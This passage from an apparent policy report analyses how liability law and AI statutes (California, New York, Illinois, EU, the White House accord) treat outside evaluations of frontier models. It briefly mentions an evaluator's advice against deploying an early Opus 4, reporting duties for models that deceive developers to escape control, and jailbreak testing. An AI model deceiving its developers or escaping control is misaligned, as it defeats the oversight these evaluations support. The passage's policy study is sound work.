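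The developer could try to keep the report privileged, so that the other side in a lawsuit can't see it. American law protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice, so the company might have its law firm hire the evaluator. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The court reasoned that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also doesn't hide the underlying facts, and a company generally can't rely on a report in its defence while keeping it secret.

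Finally, the developer could ask for findings in writing and recommendations by phone. The evaluator's staff could still testify about the call, but witnesses forget, and a victim's lawyers may never learn that it happened. This could harm safety considerably, because a manager who joins the project later won't find the advice in the file.

There is very little evidence on whether frontier developers shape outside evaluations to avoid liability. No public study or court record seems to show it. Some known practices would be consistent with that motive, such as giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" or publishing outside findings without any recommendations. But companies also have security reasons for limiting information, and evaluators may not have made recommendations. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early Opus 4, which is evidence against that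 motive, at least for that company and release.

Avoiding tests would also be risky. Once most large developers use outside evaluators, a court may consider a company careless for not using them. Still, judging by the decision model earlier in this report, extra penalties for ignored warnings can discourage voluntary testing, so the laws on testing and disclosure matter.

### What the enacted laws require

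None of the laws or agreements in the table below requires an outside evaluator's approval before a frontier model is released. They differ mainly in whether an outsider must be involved and who sees the result.

| Law or agreement | Outside test or audit required? | Result disclosed? | Reply to advice required? | Advice binding? | Defence in a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No | Summary of risk assessments, including outsiders' role | No | No | None stated |
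| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | No | No duty on developers | No | No | An audit is relevant but not decisive |
| California AB 1405, registry due by 2029 | No | To the client | No | No | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Developer's risk management | No | No | None stated |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | Summary and redacted report | No | No | None stated |
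| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Not by the Act, but usually by the Code | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | Signatories explain whether outside input informed the decision | No | None against injury claims |
| EU product liability directive, from 9 December 2026 | No | If a court orders it | No | No | Taking care is not enough |
| White House accord, voluntary | Promised | No known duty | No known duty | No | None known |

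### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An earlier version would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement. Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

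In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. One is Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which his office called the country's first framework of its kind in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

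SB 813 also says that in a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an auditor has carried out an audit under a standard the agency identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have treated the audit in much the same way without this clause. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in part, gave developers more protection. If a private body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

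The presumption would have rewarded developers for accepting outside scrutiny. It would also have tempted the certifying bodies to compete for clients by setting easy standards, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Since a victim already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case, the presumption's main effect might have been to make judges and juries take the certificate more seriously.

From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Where appropriate, the auditor's report must describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The report must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. The auditor must keep the records for at least ten years.

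These rules would make it harder for a company to get findings without recommendations, or a clean result without its caveats. A victim's lawyers could also ask a court for the records years later. However, AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably doesn't cover tests like METR's or AISI's of whether a model can design a cyberattack. The auditor gives the report to the client, which doesn't have to publish it or respond to it.

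New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Both mainly require companies to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires annual independent audits.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first of the three to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its SB 315 otherwise uses the same basic template as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

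From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also promotes a developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, could qualify as an auditor.

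The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The report must describe any important failure to comply and include any recommendations. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can, but it does not have to respond to the recommendations.

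The audit checks whether the company follows the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, but it doesn't directly test whether a particular model is safe. It happens once a year, while the largest developers release models every few months. An auditor could discover in 2029 that a company had skipped a test it promised for a model released in 2028, when it would be too late to advise against the release.

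Two other rules in SB 315 may give advice before a release more legal weight. One requires a company to comply with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to fix every universal jailbreak that outsiders report before a release, it breaks the law by launching with one unfixed. Companies can avoid this by promising less, and their existing frameworks are often vague.

The other rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that calls its safeguards robust a week after an evaluator broke them will find it hard to use this exception. A favourable report would make the same statement much easier to defend. The outside report is therefore evidence in a penalty case, much as it is in a negligence case.

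The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so a short delay to a major release could easily cost more. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. Victims can't sue under the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws and could use a published audit report in a negligence case.

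The duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours also has a gap. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A result like Apollo's on the early version of Opus 4 would probably not have to be reported. The exception makes sense, since the state would otherwise receive many reports of simulated incidents, but it means the state may not hear about some of the most serious warnings from outside evaluators.

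### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but lets developers use their own staff. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one whose safety they have already established, or they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. They must give the evaluators enough information and time, as well as "appropriate" access, for which Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels.

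Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how they decided to proceed and whether input from outsiders, including independent evaluators, informed the decision. This is the closest any of these laws and agreements comes to requiring developers to respond to outside advice. A company could still report that the advice made no difference, and the public may see only a summary. But the AI Office could compare the company's explanation with the evaluator's report, which outsiders usually can't do.

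The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. An evaluator's non-binding warning could therefore lead to a binding order from the Commission.

The new product liability directive, which covers compensation for injured people, applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write its rules into their own law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

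A favourable report is therefore less useful here than in a negligence case. It may help the developer argue that the model had no defect, but once the victim has proved a defect, the developer can't escape liability by showing that it took care. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An outside warning about the same defect would make this defence very hard to sustain, because it would show that someone had discovered the defect. A clean report supports the defence only weakly, since a better test might have found the problem.

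The directive also makes hiding a warning riskier. If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a bank or hospital that loses money can't use it. It is also unclear whether a model is defective merely because a criminal misused it. The European patient in the earlier example might not have to prove carelessness, but could still lose if the court found that misuse alone didn't make the model defective.

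### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the accord in September 2026 promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. The pledge could increase demand for outside evaluations. But as NPR describes it, a company can choose an evaluator and reject its advice without breaking the pledge.

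The accord might still matter indirectly. A judge deciding what a reasonable developer does could consider that six of the largest AI companies had agreed to use outside evaluators. This would be an argument for the victim rather than a rule the judge had to follow, and a company that had never signed would probably dispute it.

### Proposals to make outside advice binding

Some companies have called for stronger laws. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring tests by qualified outsiders of the most capable models for cyber and biological risks, loss of control, and automated AI research. Under his proposal, authorities could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a related Anthropic proposal under which evaluators would publish reviews of a developer's risk report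 and state where they disagreed. They would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the company. Those terms would be better than the ones under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require licensed auditors to check large developers twice a year. A federal centre could refer problems to the Attorney General. Both proposals would give an outsider's findings a way to reach somebody with power over the developer, which most voluntary tests lack.

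In a letter against AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. This is an exaggeration, given the work of METR, Apollo and others, but qualified auditors are in short supply. If the law requires audits before enough competent people can do them, companies may get superficial ones and cite them as proof of care.

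### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on the company's information and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the next level, they use more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

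The proposal recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the upper two aren't yet feasible. Each audit conclusion would also state the conditions under which it holds and would expire automatically when those conditions change.

The levels could be useful in court as an agreed scale, because a judge may not know whether four days of testing through prompts is thorough or cursory. In the worked example, the developer could not present a lowest-level audit as proof that it had examined everything.

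The most obvious danger is that people will mistake the audit level for a safety rating. A company could receive a very thorough audit that finds its safeguards very poor, yet advertise only the high level. A scale that starts at current practice may also make weak tests look official. Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out the audits. They know the subject well but would benefit from more demand for their services.

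An earlier version of California's SB 813 proposed a different grading scheme. A seven-member commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for companies that did substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether the standards were advice or de facto regulation. The final law has neither the commission nor the two tiers.

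### Protection for good-faith testers

Safe harbours for testers could cover two kinds of legal risk. A researcher who tests a public model without permission may break the company's terms of use, and the company could ban or sue them. An evaluator working with the company's permission faces claims from people who later suffer harm, as the previous section described.

Protecting outsiders from the developer is easier to justify, because it lets them report faults the company would prefer to keep quiet. The main objection is that a criminal could pretend to be a researcher. A law could reduce this problem by protecting only people who report what they find privately and promptly and don't use it to harm anyone.

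The business groups that opposed AB 1405 would probably object to shielding auditors from lawsuits by injured people, since they wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence. They may sincerely want reliable auditors, but their members would also face fewer tests if small non-profits couldn't afford the risk of being sued.

Neither protection would remove the developer's own reason to avoid written warnings. One way to remove it would be to keep outside reports out of court. American law already bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which lets the board analyse an accident without deciding who should pay. A similar rule for AI evaluations could make developers more willing to invite blunt advice.

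But the board writes its reports after an accident, while an AI evaluator's warning may come in time to prevent one. If victims could never show that a developer had received the warning, the developer would have less to fear from ignoring it. A narrower rule could keep the warning out of court only if the developer had answered it in writing, fixed the fault by a set deadline and let the evaluator check the repair. If the developer released the model without doing so, the victim could show the court the warning.
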